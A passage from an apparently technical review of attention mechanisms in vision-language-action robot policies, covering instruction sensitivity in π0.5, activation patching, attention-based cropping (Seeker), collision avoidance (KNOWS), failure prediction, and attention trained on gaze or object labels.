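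π0.5 clearly uses the instruction, so "blindness" is too strong a word. On the Goal suite, it completed the original task in 90% to 94% of attempts with an impossible instruction, but Grant and colleagues measured 5.8% with an empty one. An impossible instruction changes only a word or two, and the remaining words are usually enough to identify one of the ten familiar tasks. π0.5 seems to use the instruction to select a task it has learned, even when some of the words don't match. Consistent with this, when Grant and colleagues instructed π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

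Some impossible instructions are also poor tests of understanding, because a person asked for the white bowl might reasonably hand over a black one if it's the only bowl there.

Zhang and colleagues try to fix the problem by changing attention weights while the policy runs. Their method, Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration, finds attention sinks among the text tokens, reduces their weight to 60% of its original value and moves the other 40% to the remaining text tokens. If a head puts 0.80 of its weight on the image, 0.15 on a sink in the text and 0.05 on the instruction's words, the words end up with 0.11 and the sink with 0.09.

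The method's equations only move weight from one part of the text to another, so the image keeps its 0.80 share of attention, although the paper presents the method as a correction for attention that favours vision. The paper also measures the influence of language by the text's share of attention in the last layer. This is a poor measure for π0.5, where the instruction reaches the action largely through the image patches.

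On the Goal suite, the method reduced average success under impossible instructions from 96% to 65% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 85% to 42% for π0, but only from 93% to 90% for π0.5. Success with normal instructions changed by 1.5 points or less on average, so the method doesn't simply damage the policies. But π0, which changed the most, used a different, "contrastive" version of the method, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of moving attention between text tokens.

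A policy may also fail more often because it has become more sensitive to unusual wording of any kind, not because it detects the contradiction. One could test this with unfamiliar instructions that can be carried out, such as "put the bowl on the round plate" when the plate is round. A policy that had become better at interpreting instructions would still succeed.

### Replaying one task inside another

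Grant and colleagues also used activation patching over whole episodes. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then inserted them at every step of an episode with a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and completed the task in its new instruction in only 2.6%. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

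They repeated the experiment on a real robot arm with two tasks. With the inserted activations, the arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without them. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its gripper on nothing.

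Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 has learned movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, not to objects. This is hard to accept because they overwrote activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at every position that represents an action, where the network has largely finished computing the movement. Even a policy that located every object perfectly would repeat an old movement if someone replaced its nearly finished output with an old one. When the researchers left the activations alone, the arm went to the moved object, so on those trials the policy as a whole was following the object.

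The effect was also much weaker in some other models. The recorded task prevailed 52.1% of the time in SmolVLA and 57.0% in GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia. In SmolVLA, inserting the activations into the part that generates actions made the recorded task prevail 78.6% of the time, compared with 25.6% when inserting them into the vision-language part, which tended to make the robot stall. This supports the paper's more modest claim that the vision-language part helps select the goal and the action part works out the movement.

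A simple classifier could tell from a model's late-layer activations which type of instruction it had received, with over 99% accuracy, even in models whose behaviour the instruction hardly affected. The activations therefore contained information that had little influence on behaviour. Similarly, an object can receive attention without having much influence on what the policy does.

### When a shortcut for patching fails

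In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched activations at individual layers of the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They corrupted the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming objects that weren't in the scene, and deleting the text.

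Exact patching needs a separate run for every layer and position, so they relied mainly on a cheaper estimate called attribution patching. If $a$ is an activation and $\mathcal{M}$ is the error in the predicted action, the estimated effect of restoring the clean activation is

$$(a^{\text{clean}}-a^{\text{corrupt}})\cdot\nabla_{a^{\text{corrupt}}}\mathcal{M}$$

This method multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of the error. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimate for every layer at once. The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between the two activations.

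Wulff and Cangelosi checked the estimates against exact patching on a subset of layers. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, so the π0.5 estimates were practically useless. They were worst for reversed directions. In four layers of π0.5, exact patching showed a large effect, with values from −0.05 to −0.35, where a negative value means that restoring the clean activation reduced the error. The estimates for those layers were almost zero or slightly positive.

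A threshold could explain this, as the paper suggests. Suppose an internal number is +3 for "left plate" and −3 for "right plate", and the arm goes left whenever the number is positive. At −3, a small change doesn't affect the movement, so the slope is zero and so is the estimate. But changing the number to +3 sends the arm to the left plate. Such thresholds are likely when a policy chooses between two objects, so gradient-weighted attention maps, which also rely on slopes, could fail in the same way.

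The results for GR00T N1.7 are more trustworthy. Reversed directions had the largest effects in its early layers, and naming an object that wasn't in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This again suggests that the policy responds to some parts of an instruction and barely to others. However, Wulff and Cangelosi measured every error against the original demonstration. If the instruction changed from the left plate to the right one and the policy correctly switched plates, its error would rise just as it would if the new word had disrupted its actions. Distinguishing these cases would require letting the robot act on the changed instruction and seeing which plate it chose.

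## Using learned attention maps to crop images, find targets and predict failure

Another way to test an attention map is to use it in a second system and see whether that system works. For example, a program could crop the camera image to the patches with the most attention. If a robot that sees only the crop still picks up block A, the map must usually have included what the robot needed. This test measures performance, whereas overlap scores such as those of Shi and colleagues compare a map with labels.

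The second system uses the attention map directly, whereas the original policy's later layers can discard the information that attention collected. If cropping with the map works, that shows the map contains usable information about the target, but not how much that information influenced the original policy's actions.

### How Seeker learns where to look

The most thorough example is Seeker, a module that Zhuang and colleagues trained to predict robot actions. Seeker then selects a region of interest (ROI), and a separate policy learns to control the robot from a crop of that region.

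Seeker starts from the features of DINOv3, a large pretrained image model that stays frozen throughout. DINOv3 turns each image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, and Seeker then works as follows:

1. It builds a query from an identifier for the task, the position of the robot's hand and the state of the gripper.
2. The query attends to the 196 patches through several heads. Head $h$ produces an attention map $A_h$ and a context vector $C_h$, which is the weighted sum of the patches' contents.
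3. Seeker gives each head a weight $\omega_h$ that depends on how well its context matches the query, and merges the heads.
4. The merged context changes the query, and the new query attends to the patches again.

With learned functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the merging and updating steps are

$$\tilde A=\sum_h\omega_hA_h,\qquad \tilde C=\sum_h\omega_hC_h,\qquad Q\leftarrow\big(1+\gamma(\tilde C)\big)\odot Q+\beta(\tilde C)$$

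Seeker computes attention three times and keeps the last map. Repetition helps because the robot's own state often leaves the target ambiguous. When the gripper is open above the table, for instance, block A could be anywhere. The first pass can detect how the blocks are arranged, and later passes can use that information.

During training, the final context goes to a temporary network that predicts the demonstrator's action. The prediction error trains the attention, without any labels for where to look. Zhuang and colleagues then discard the action network and freeze Seeker.

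The crop is a box around the smallest set of patches that together hold 80% of the attention mass. If block A's patches hold 50% and block B's hold 35%, the box must include patches from both. It will also include block C if C stands between them, so the crop is less selective than the attention map.

### Success rates with the crops

Zhuang and colleagues trained policies on six simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each. The tasks include stacking three cubes, making coffee and threading a needle.

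| What the policy receives from the fixed camera | Average success |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 32.5% |
| Whole image, with mirrored copies added to the training data | 37.1% |
| Crop around a predicted gripper position | 42.6% |
| Whole image plus the location and size of Seeker's box | 39.4% |
| Seeker's crop at low resolution | 61.2% |
| Seeker's crop | 62.6% |
| Crop from privileged labels | 64.2% |

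The best comparable baseline, which scored 42.6%, learned to predict where the gripper would next stop, open or close. The privileged crops used simulator data on which part of which object mattered at each stage. They aren't an upper limit on performance, because a crop around one object can leave out something else the robot needs to see. Seeker slightly outperformed them on three tasks and did worse on the other three, with the largest gap on threading (38.0% against 44.7%).

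Most of the gain came from removing the rest of the image, as two variants show. Telling the policy where the box is, without cropping, achieved only 39.4%, so the box's coordinates don't explain the gain. Cropping without the extra resolution achieved 61.2%, so sharper detail isn't the main reason. But the policy also had an uncropped wrist camera, so the crop didn't have to contain everything the policy needed.

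The advantage shrank with more data but didn't disappear. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, policies using Seeker's crops succeeded 77.9% of the time, compared with 70.2% for policies using whole images with mirrored copies.

On a real robot, Seeker's average success rate over three tasks was 76.7%, compared with 48.3% for the best baseline. When the team changed the lighting or background, Seeker averaged 60.0% and the best baseline 20.0%. In these experiments, the team also used Seeker's map to choose which parts of the training images to alter most with random textures, so the improvement can't be attributed to the crop alone.

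The same frozen Seeker also improved policies that receive three-dimensional point clouds instead of images. On three of the six tasks, adding Seeker's crop, which removes the points outside its box, to a manual crop of the workspace raised success by an average of 30.3 percentage points. On two of the others, putting a nut on a peg and assembling three pieces, success stayed below 10%. Because Seeker's map helped policies with a different kind of input, it must contain fairly general information about where the task is happening.

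Yet Seeker itself can hardly do the tasks. When Zhuang and colleagues let its temporary action network control the robot, average success was close to zero, and the best result was 20%, on stacking cubes. Seeker had learned where to look but had lost the fine detail needed to act. A map's usefulness for cropping is therefore weak evidence of how well the network that produced it would control a robot.

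### What it took to get tidy crops

Training on actions moved Seeker's attention towards relevant regions, but the raw maps were often broad. To tighten them, Zhuang and colleagues trained a second Seeker that could see only the patches inside the first one's box. They then trained the first Seeker not to attend to anything outside the second one's smaller box. The procedure uses no object labels, but action prediction alone did not produce the tighter maps.

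They also had to disturb the training images by blending, on average, half of each batch with a random texture, which made up 40% of each blended image. Without this blending, attention early in training went to irrelevant visual details. Introducing it gradually worked less well, because the attention had already begun to favour misleading cues. This fits the gradient formula, in which learning is fastest for items that already have large weights.

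The maps also depended on how Seeker learned to predict actions. The default method, diffusion, adds noise to the demonstrator's action and trains the network to predict the noise. The team compared the boxes from diffusion with those from three other methods, using intersection over union. Agreement was 0.67 for flow matching, 0.50 for a method called IMLE and 0.30 for predicting the action directly. These scores measure agreement with diffusion, not accuracy, so 0.30 doesn't prove that direct prediction found the wrong objects, but its maps were noisier. All four methods learned from the same kind of demonstrations, so knowing that a policy was trained on actions isn't enough to predict what its attention will learn.

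As mentioned earlier, attention drifted towards the next target during training with two cameras, and this also produced bad crops. Zhuang and colleagues attributed the drift to the wrist camera, which already supplied the details of the current grasp. They therefore trained Seeker on the fixed camera first and added the wrist camera later.

Varied object positions seem to help, as in the example with three blocks on a line, but the measured effect was small. Success over three tasks averaged 61.6% with the equivalent of 25 demonstrations chosen for variety, compared with 58.4% for the 25 least varied. On cube stacking, the least varied set did slightly better.

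### Attention inside the policy

In Seeker, one network produces the attention map and another acts. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the attention inside the policy. A single learned query attends to the features of a frozen image model, and the rest of the policy receives only the weighted result and the robot's readings of its own state. The query is trained on the error in the predicted action.

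In tests with 14 image models on ten simulated tasks, this design made little difference in familiar scenes, raising average success from 63.1% to 66.4%. It helped much more with new lighting or table textures, tripling the success rate for some models. It didn't help two of the weaker models, including CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions.

A real robot had to put a small box into a can. In familiar scenes, it succeeded 87.5% of the time without the attention layer and 85.0% with it. When up to seven household items were also on the table, its success rate dropped to 17.5% without the layer and 75.0% with it.

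These results are better evidence about a policy's own attention than Seeker's are, because here the policy depends on the weighted result. But the comparison is between two designs, and nobody changed the weights within one policy. The image model had also mixed information between patches before the query attended to them.

Tsagkas and colleagues also compared attention maps with success in the altered scenes. Success had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of attention on the robot and the relevant objects, and −0.87 with entropy, which is high when attention is spread out. Both figures pool policies with and without the new layer. The layer concentrated attention and raised success, so the difference between the two groups could produce much of the correlation. Entropy also ignores location, so a map focused entirely on the wrong object would have low entropy. Because entropy predicted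 success at least as well as attention on the right regions did, the correlations can't show that success depended on attending to the right object.

The map from a single learned query was much less useful for cropping than Seeker's. When Zhuang and colleagues cropped images with a version of it, the downstream policy succeeded 55.3% of the time at stacking cubes and 26.0% at putting a square nut on a peg. Whole images gave 52.7% and 22.0%, and Seeker's crops gave 81.3% and 46.0%. The single query probably did worse because it doesn't depend on the robot's state. Seeker with only one look, which uses that state, reached 71.3% and 32.7%.

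### KNOWS: one head as a target detector

Seeker and Attentive Feature Aggregation both train new attention layers. Park and colleagues instead used attention from an already trained policy, π0.5, to prevent collisions. Their system, KNOWS, has to keep the robot's hand away from everything except the object it is about to touch. For example, objects B, C and D are obstacles while the arm reaches for A, but B becomes the target when the arm places A.

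KNOWS identifies the target with a single attention head, the third in layer 12. For each object $i$, it adds up the attention mass $m_{i,t}$ over several recent steps and divides by the object's visible area $\alpha_{i,t}$ over the same steps:

$$d_i=\frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}}{\sum_t \alpha_{i,t}}$$

If A covers 1,000 pixels and has 20% of the attention, while C covers 5,000 pixels and has 30%, A's density is more than three times C's, so KNOWS would choose A even though C has more attention in total. If the two highest densities are too close, KNOWS treats every object as an obstacle.

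A safety filter then changes the policy's action as little as possible. It represents the hand and each obstacle as ellipsoids with centres $c_R$ and $c_O$, and estimates the gap between them along a direction $n$:

$$h=n^\top(c_R-c_O)-\sqrt{n^\top Q_Rn}-\sqrt{n^\top Q_On}$$

The first term is the distance between the ellipsoids' centres. The square roots subtract how far each ellipsoid extends towards the other, and $Q_R$ and $Q_O$ describe their shapes. The filter requires $h_{t+1}\ge(1-\gamma_h)h_t$. If the gap is 10 cm and $\gamma_h$ is 0.2, the next movement must leave at least 8 cm, so the closer the hand gets to an obstacle, the more slowly it can approach. Park and colleagues call this a practical margin rather than a formal guarantee, and it doesn't protect the rest of the arm.

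Reading the attention head takes 0.8 milliseconds. The whole safety step takes 49 milliseconds, just fast enough to run 20 times a second.

### Collisions with still and moving obstacles

Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's true position at the start of the episode but never updated it. The obstacle stays still in levels I and II and moves in level III. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision.

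| Suite | I: fixed filter | I: KNOWS | II: fixed filter | II: KNOWS | III: fixed filter | III: KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 26.0 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 62.0 | 29.0 |
| Object | 4.0 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 17.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Goal | 9.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 90.5 | 30.5 |
| Long | 32.0 | 45.5 | 14.0 | 39.5 | 80.5 | 34.0 |

With moving obstacles, KNOWS cut the average collision rate from 71% to 27%. This is weak evidence about attention because KNOWS updates every object's position at each step, while the other filter keeps avoiding a place that the obstacle has left. A fairer comparison would use a filter that tracks the objects in the same way but gets the target's identity from the simulator.

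With stationary obstacles, where tracking matters less, KNOWS had more collisions than the fixed filter in seven of eight comparisons. It did worst on level II of the Long suite, where 24.0% of episodes were both successful and free of collisions, compared with 42.5% for the fixed filter. Choosing the wrong targets may have contributed, but so may errors in locating objects, which the fixed filter avoided because it received the true position.

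Task success gives better evidence that the head usually finds the target. If KNOWS chose the wrong object, its filter would tend to push the hand away from the right one. But in five of the eight settings with stationary obstacles, π0.5 completed the task more often with KNOWS than with no filter. On the Goal suite at level I, for example, success rose from 51.0% to 87.0%. The exceptions were level I of Spatial and both levels of Long, where success fell by 4.5 to 12 points.

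### Finding a good head with labels

Park and colleagues say KNOWS needs no extra training or supervision, but they used object labels to choose the head. They picked the one that scored highest in the four-episode ranking described earlier.

Choosing a head in this way doesn't change π0.5, so the head's behaviour comes from the original training, which used bounding boxes as well as actions. However, the researchers used labels to choose the head, so their result shows only that π0.5 has a head that tracks targets, not that its attention does so in general. *Action QFormer* (2026) shows that in another VLA, some heads concentrate near the target while others drift to irrelevant regions.

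Searching through many heads can also produce a good match by luck. If each of 144 heads had a 2% chance of matching the labels by accident, the chance that at least one did would be 95%. Testing the chosen head on new data helps rule this out. KNOWS mostly passes this test, because the four episodes came from the Spatial suite and the same head was also useful on Object and Goal.

Attention heads can sometimes be chosen without labels. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) selected heads in ordinary vision-language models that put a large share of their attention on the image and concentrated it in compact clusters. The researchers then compared the heads' attention maps with object outlines. The maps of heads that met the criteria more often also overlapped more with the described objects, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in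 every model. Because the selection didn't use labels, this agreement is evidence about the heads themselves.

Labels can also be used to train attention heads as well as to select among them. *Lift, See, Act* (Ge, Ding and colleagues, 2026) picks the attention map that best matches a person's hand in a video, then trains other heads to copy it. The attention in those heads is therefore no longer the result of training on actions alone.

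### Early attention and later success

Park and colleagues also tested whether the chosen head could predict failure. They recorded its attention in 80 episodes from the Long suite, of which 44 succeeded and 36 failed. They switched KNOWS off, so the attention had no effect on the safety filter.

They report the results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen successful episode and $s^-$ that of a randomly chosen failed one, then

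$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12P(s^+=s^-)$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These episodes form 44 × 36 = 1,584 pairs of one success and one failure, so an AUC of 0.93 means the successful episode had the higher score in about 1,470 of them.

That was the AUC for attention mass on the target early in the episode. Over the whole episode, it was only 0.78. For attention density, the early AUC was 0.89 for the target and 0.55 for the destination, which isn't relevant yet. With 80 episodes, 0.55 is easily compatible with chance. The contrast suggests that success is associated with attention to the current target rather than to task objects in general.

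The recordings are passive, however, so they establish a correlation but not a cause. An obstacle near the target could draw attention away from it and also get in the arm's way. Some tasks could have both smaller targets and harder grasps. In either case, attention would predict failure without contributing to it.

The time window may also inflate the result. The early window ends when the robot first picks something up or after a third of the episode, whichever comes first. It can therefore last much longer when the robot misses its target than when it grasps it quickly, so the score for a miss may include attention from after the mistake. The score could then partly detect failures that have already begun instead of predicting them. Using the same first few seconds of every episode would avoid this.

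To test whether the head's attention to the target affects success, one would change that attention, keep the scene the same and measure the success rate. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) comes closer to this with a policy that uses stored demonstrations. It reports that masking either of two peaks in the policy's attention lowers success, although it used only 21 runs.

### Is attention better than watching the robot move?

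Predicting failure from attention is more interesting if the robot's movements don't already predict it. Darwish and colleagues tested this with four policies on reworded LIBERO instructions. Their monitor tracks the four attention totals described earlier and compares the sequence with one from a successful attempt, allowing for differences in speed. It stops the robot if the two sequences differ for at least three seconds.

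The table shows the percentage of failures each signal caught under the same stopping rule, which mistakenly stopped 3% to 5% of successful attempts.

| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention monitor | 87 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| Attention to the named objects only | 51 | 53 | 40 | 82 |
| Robot's actions only | 72 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Classifier on internal activations | 73 | 100 | 80 | 82 |

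The full monitor was the most consistent, but using the robot's actions alone worked as well or better for UniVLA and π0.5. For OpenVLA-OFT, which failed only 15 times, the difference is a single episode. The only substantial sign that attention helped comes from OpenVLA, which failed 67 times. Attention to the named objects was a much weaker signal on its own, so the monitor's success depends on the whole pattern over time.

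In most of the failures that the monitor did not detect, the policy attended to the correct object but the gripper physically missed it. Seeker showed the same gap between attending to the right place and being able to act.

Internal signals other than attention also predict failure. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, trained simple probes on π0.5's activations, and they matched or outperformed monitors based on separate vision-language models. Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used hidden layers to predict both failure and its type. Information about how a task is going seems to be available in many parts of these networks, so finding it in attention doesn't show that it originates there.

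### Navigation heads

In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to NaVILA, a VLA that guides a mobile robot along a route described in words. They searched its 1,024 heads for ones whose attention moves from the start of the instruction to the end as the robot advances. They ranked these heads by how much their behavior differed on and off the correct path, using labels computed from reference routes. They then chose to use three heads, based on a search over 9,000 settings.

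Their detector divides the current entropy of these heads' attention by its average over the previous ten steps. It raises an alarm when the ratio stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. Jeong and colleagues describe a high ratio as a sudden spread of attention, but steady entropy gives a ratio of 1, which would also trigger the alarm after nine steps. The detector may therefore respond to a lack of progress through the instruction as much as to a sudden spread of attention.

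With the heads and settings fixed in advance, the detector caught 44.6% of episodes with a deviation in environments familiar from training and raised false alarms in 11.7% of normal ones. In new environments, the figures were 41.9% and 9.6%, compared with 29.6% and 5.9% for a simple rule that checks whether the robot has stopped moving. On a second dataset, with newly chosen heads and settings, detection in new environments fell to 32.7%. The heads contain a signal that transfers to new routes, but the detector misses more than half of the deviations. The signal concerns which part of the instruction matches what the robot has seen, so it isn't evidence that the heads pick out relevant objects.

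## Comparing it with attention trained on gaze or object labels

Researchers can also tell a policy where to attend while it learns, by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

The first term is the usual error in the predicted action. The second measures how far the attention map is from a target map, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives action-only training, which is the natural control.

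If the policy succeeds more often with the extra term, training on actions alone left something unlearned, at least with that amount of data and training time. The improvement may not come from learning where to look, because an extra training task can help a policy in other ways. A stricter control keeps the extra term but gives it an uninformative target.

An improvement doesn't make the supervised weights faithful, either. The extra loss term falls when the attention map matches the labels, whether or not the action depends on the map. Pruthi and colleagues used a similar penalty to reduce a classifier's attention to gendered words, but the classifier kept using those words. Training can likewise increase attention to block A without increasing A's influence on the action. A high overlap score is also no longer evidence that the policy learned which objects matter without supervision.

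### Ways to supervise attention

An early attempt had no attention weights inside the policy at all. Abolghasemi, Mazaheri and colleagues (2018), in *Pay attention!*, taught an inexpensive robot arm to follow commands such as "Push the red plate to the left". A separate teacher network attended to 196 regions of the camera image and had to recover the words of the command from what it attended to. It therefore learned to pick out the red plate without anyone outlining plates. The policy compressed each image into a short vector, from which another network had to rebuild both the image $x$ and a copy $m$ masked by the teacher's attention:

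$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\|x'-x\|^2+\|m'-m\|^2$$

The teacher's map affected the policy only by changing which details the vector kept.

In 100 attempts, ten at each of ten picking and pushing tasks, this policy succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 43% for an earlier network that the team rebuilt without the teacher's attention. When someone took the object away or waved a hand in front of the camera, the success rates fell to 57% and 5%. A version trained on the action error alone succeeded 14% of the time without disturbances, so learning to reconstruct images probably accounts for much of the improvement over action-only training.

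Abolghasemi and colleagues also put a cut-out gorilla in view, and it vanished from the rebuilt images. They took this as a sign that the policy's vector left out the gorilla. But the network that rebuilt the images was trained on scenes without gorillas, so it may have been unable to draw one. The robot also carried on with its task, which is better evidence that the vector left out the gorilla.

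In *ReconVLA*, a second module uses the policy's visual outputs to reconstruct, from noise, only the part of the image that the robot should manipulate. When the task is to put a blue block on a pink one, this encourages the outputs to retain the details of the correct block. The loss doesn't specify any attention weights, so they change only if attending to the block makes it easier to reconstruct. Good reconstruction would show that the outputs contain information about the block, but not that the action depends on it.

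Other methods compare the weights with a target directly. If $G_j$ is the share of human gaze on patch $j$, $A_j$ is the attention on it, and $M$ is the set of patches on the labelled object, the usual losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gaze}}=\sum_j G_j\log\frac{G_j}{A_j},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=-\log\sum_{j\in M}A_j$$

Suppose a person reaching for block A divides their gaze equally between A and B, while the policy puts nearly all its attention on A. The mask loss is close to zero if the label for this stage is A. The gaze loss is large because almost no attention falls on B, where the person also looked. The mask loss also doesn't constrain which part of A the policy attends to.

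### Object masks and π0

The most detailed comparison with object labels comes from *GuidedVLA* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026), which adds a set of attention heads to the action-generating part of π0. The object heads learn to attend to the mask of the current object, which changes with the stage of the task. For stacking A on B, the label would switch from A to B after the grasp. The skill heads learn to recognise what the robot is doing, such as picking or placing, and the depth heads attend only to features from a separate depth-estimation network.

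The table gives success rates in per cent on two simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-Plus changes the camera, lighting, object layout and other features of LIBERO tasks, and RoboTwin 2.0 uses a two-armed robot.

| Policy | LIBERO-Plus, all changes | LIBERO-Plus, layout changes | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| π0 with object heads | 73.4 | 77.4 | 86.8 |
| π0 with skill heads | 72.5 | 76.3 | 85.0 |
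| π0 with depth heads | 71.7 | 72.8 | 86.4 |
| π0 with all three | 75.4 | 79.9 | 90.6 |

Action-only training clearly left room for improvement, but the skill heads helped almost as much as the object heads, although their labels don't mark where anything is. Together, the three kinds of head gained only about half the sum of their separate gains. Some of each gain may therefore come from something they share, such as the extra branch of the network. Jia and colleagues report that their design beat matched controls, including one that trained every head on every objective, and conclude that extra capacity isn't the whole explanation.

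The Object suite of LIBERO-Plus gives more specific evidence that attention to objects helps. The object heads raised success there from 74.1% to 82.5%, while the other two kinds of head reached about 79%. When the wording of instructions changed, the object heads made almost no difference (63.1% without them, 63.5% with them).

On real robots, the full system succeeded in 75.8% of trials across six tasks, compared with 55.8% for π0. The gain was much smaller with the object heads alone. Across the two tasks chosen to test them, under three sets of conditions, they succeeded in 73 of 120 trials and π0 in 66, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

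Jia and colleagues also measured how much attention fell on the object. The share rose from 8.1% in π0 to 84.0% with guidance, and the most-attended patch was on the object 84.7% of the time, up from 2.2%. Yet π0 completes about two thirds of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, so a policy can often succeed with little of its attention on the object.

To test whether better attention leads to more success, they trained policies to put between 25% and 100% of the object heads' attention inside a mask of the object and gripper. As that share increased, success with changed layouts rose steadily from 61.3% to 74.6%. But about 8 of those 13 points only bring success back to the level of unguided π0, which put 26.5% of its attention inside the mask and succeeded 69.6% of the time on the same test. Forcing the heads to keep three quarters of their attention outside the mask was worse than giving no guidance.

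Each level of attention in this experiment also comes from a differently trained policy, so the experiment doesn't measure how attention influences behavior within one policy. A direct test would be to force the finished policy's object heads to attend to block C and check whether the arm moves toward C.

Such a test matters because the new heads could match the masks perfectly and still have little effect on the policy's actions. Their output reaches the rest of the network through a layer that starts at zero, and the action loss determines how much gets through. The connection also affects performance. On three RoboTwin tasks, *GuidedVLA* reports 83.3% success with this layer but 64.0% when the object heads' output is added directly to that of the original heads. Unguided π0 averages 67.3% on those tasks, so object supervision didn't help when the outputs were added directly.

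### Training on human gaze

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* uses predicted gaze because few robot datasets record where the operator looked. A network trained on first-person videos estimates where a person would look in each frame, and a gaze loss trains π0 to attend more to those places. After 30,000 training steps, average success on four LIBERO suites was 90.8%, compared with 82.0% for action-only training. The same method raised OpenVLA's average from 68.5% to 74.2%.

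The paper's supplement includes the strict control described above. These are the results on the Spatial suite:

| Target for attention | Success |
|---|---|
| None (action-only training) | 85.9% |
| Gaze predicted from video | 95.5% |
| The same predictor after further training on real eye-tracking data | 94.8% |
| Gaze predicted from single images | 86.3% |
| Equal attention to every patch | 57.1% |

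The extra loss hurts performance when its target is uninformative and doesn't help when the target is weak, so the benefit depends on where the target directs attention. Testing these targets gives stronger evidence than comparing only with ordinary training.

However, the gain may partly reflect faster learning. The action-only policy's average was still rising, from 68.8% at 20,000 steps to 82.0% at 30,000, so with more training it might have caught up. More than half of the gain on the Spatial suite comes from one of its ten tasks, picking up a bowl next to a plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%. On two other tasks, gaze training lowered success by 7 to 9 points.

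*GazeAct*, from the same research group, uses real gaze instead of predicted gaze. Twenty operators controlled a two-armed robot while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the camera feed, producing 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. Training on this gaze data raised average success over 18 real tasks from 48.1% to 58.6%. On LIBERO-Spatial it raised success from 57.9% to 69.6%, but that baseline is low compared with the 98.5% that Shi and colleagues' π0.5 achieved on the same suite. The comparison therefore can't show that policies are unable to learn the same information from actions alone.

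Neither result shows that the gaze-trained map influences the action. In both papers, the loss applies to a query that summarises the instruction, but the policy generates movements with separate queries. Both kinds of query use the same image-patch keys, so training the attention of one can change the attention of the other, but the map in the figures doesn't show where the action queries attended.

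### Is human gaze the right standard?

The supplement to *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* measures agreement between gaze and attention as the share of predicted gaze that falls on the ten patches with the most attention. The average was 19% for the action-only policy and 51% for the gaze-trained one.

With 256 patches, ten random ones would capture about 4%, so the action-only policy agreed with predicted gaze nearly five times as well as chance. Some of this agreement may come from a shared bias toward the middle of the image, and π0's earlier training on images and text may also have contributed. The gaze-trained policy's 51% is less informative because that policy had learned to match the same kind of prediction.

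The predictions are reasonably close to real gaze. When the researchers tracked the eyes of people watching videos of the simulated tasks, the 32 patches people looked at most and the 32 ranked highest by the predictions had an intersection over union of 69%. But these people were watching a robot rather than controlling one, which may call for different eye movements.

Even error-free gaze data would be an imperfect standard for a policy, because people tend to look at an object before their hand reaches it and often look to the next one early. An operator about to grasp A may already be looking at B, so a policy that sensibly attends only to A would get a low agreement score. The gaze paper averages gaze over neighbouring frames partly to include this looking ahead, which makes the target less specific to the current stage.

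People also have to move their eyes because they see fine detail only near the centre of their vision. They can still use the rest of the scene, including the table's edge and the position of the arm, without looking directly at it. A policy's image encoder processes every patch at the same resolution, so it doesn't have this reason to concentrate on one place. When the researchers blurred the images away from the predicted gaze point, success on the Spatial suite fell to 78.5%, about 7 points below the ordinary policy with no gaze training, so the policy evidently needs information from places where people don't look.

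Multiple cameras cause another mismatch. *GazeAct*'s operators viewed one camera at a time, while the policy receives all of them at once. The researchers project each gaze point into the other views. When the projection fails, they use the centre of the image as the target, so some of the "human gaze" in the training data doesn't record where anyone looked.

Disagreement with gaze can also reveal real errors. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the gaze-trained policy's attention was on a cabinet handle. But this looks like an error because the robot needed the bowl, and we can tell that without knowing where people look.

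### Attention that a user can correct

Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedAttention*, come closest to testing a supervised map by intervention. Their policy predicts a few keypoints in the camera image, such as the end of a cable and the base of a pole. These aren't softmax weights, but they play a similar role, because the part that generates movements receives visual information only through vectors associated with them. A linear layer converts each vector $f_i$ into a position:

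$$p_i=Wf_i+b$$

For training, a person clicks on the correct points in the first frame of each demonstration, and a tracking program follows them through the rest. When the robot is running, a user can move a misplaced point in the first frame. The system then computes a vector for the new position and gives the policy that vector instead of its own.

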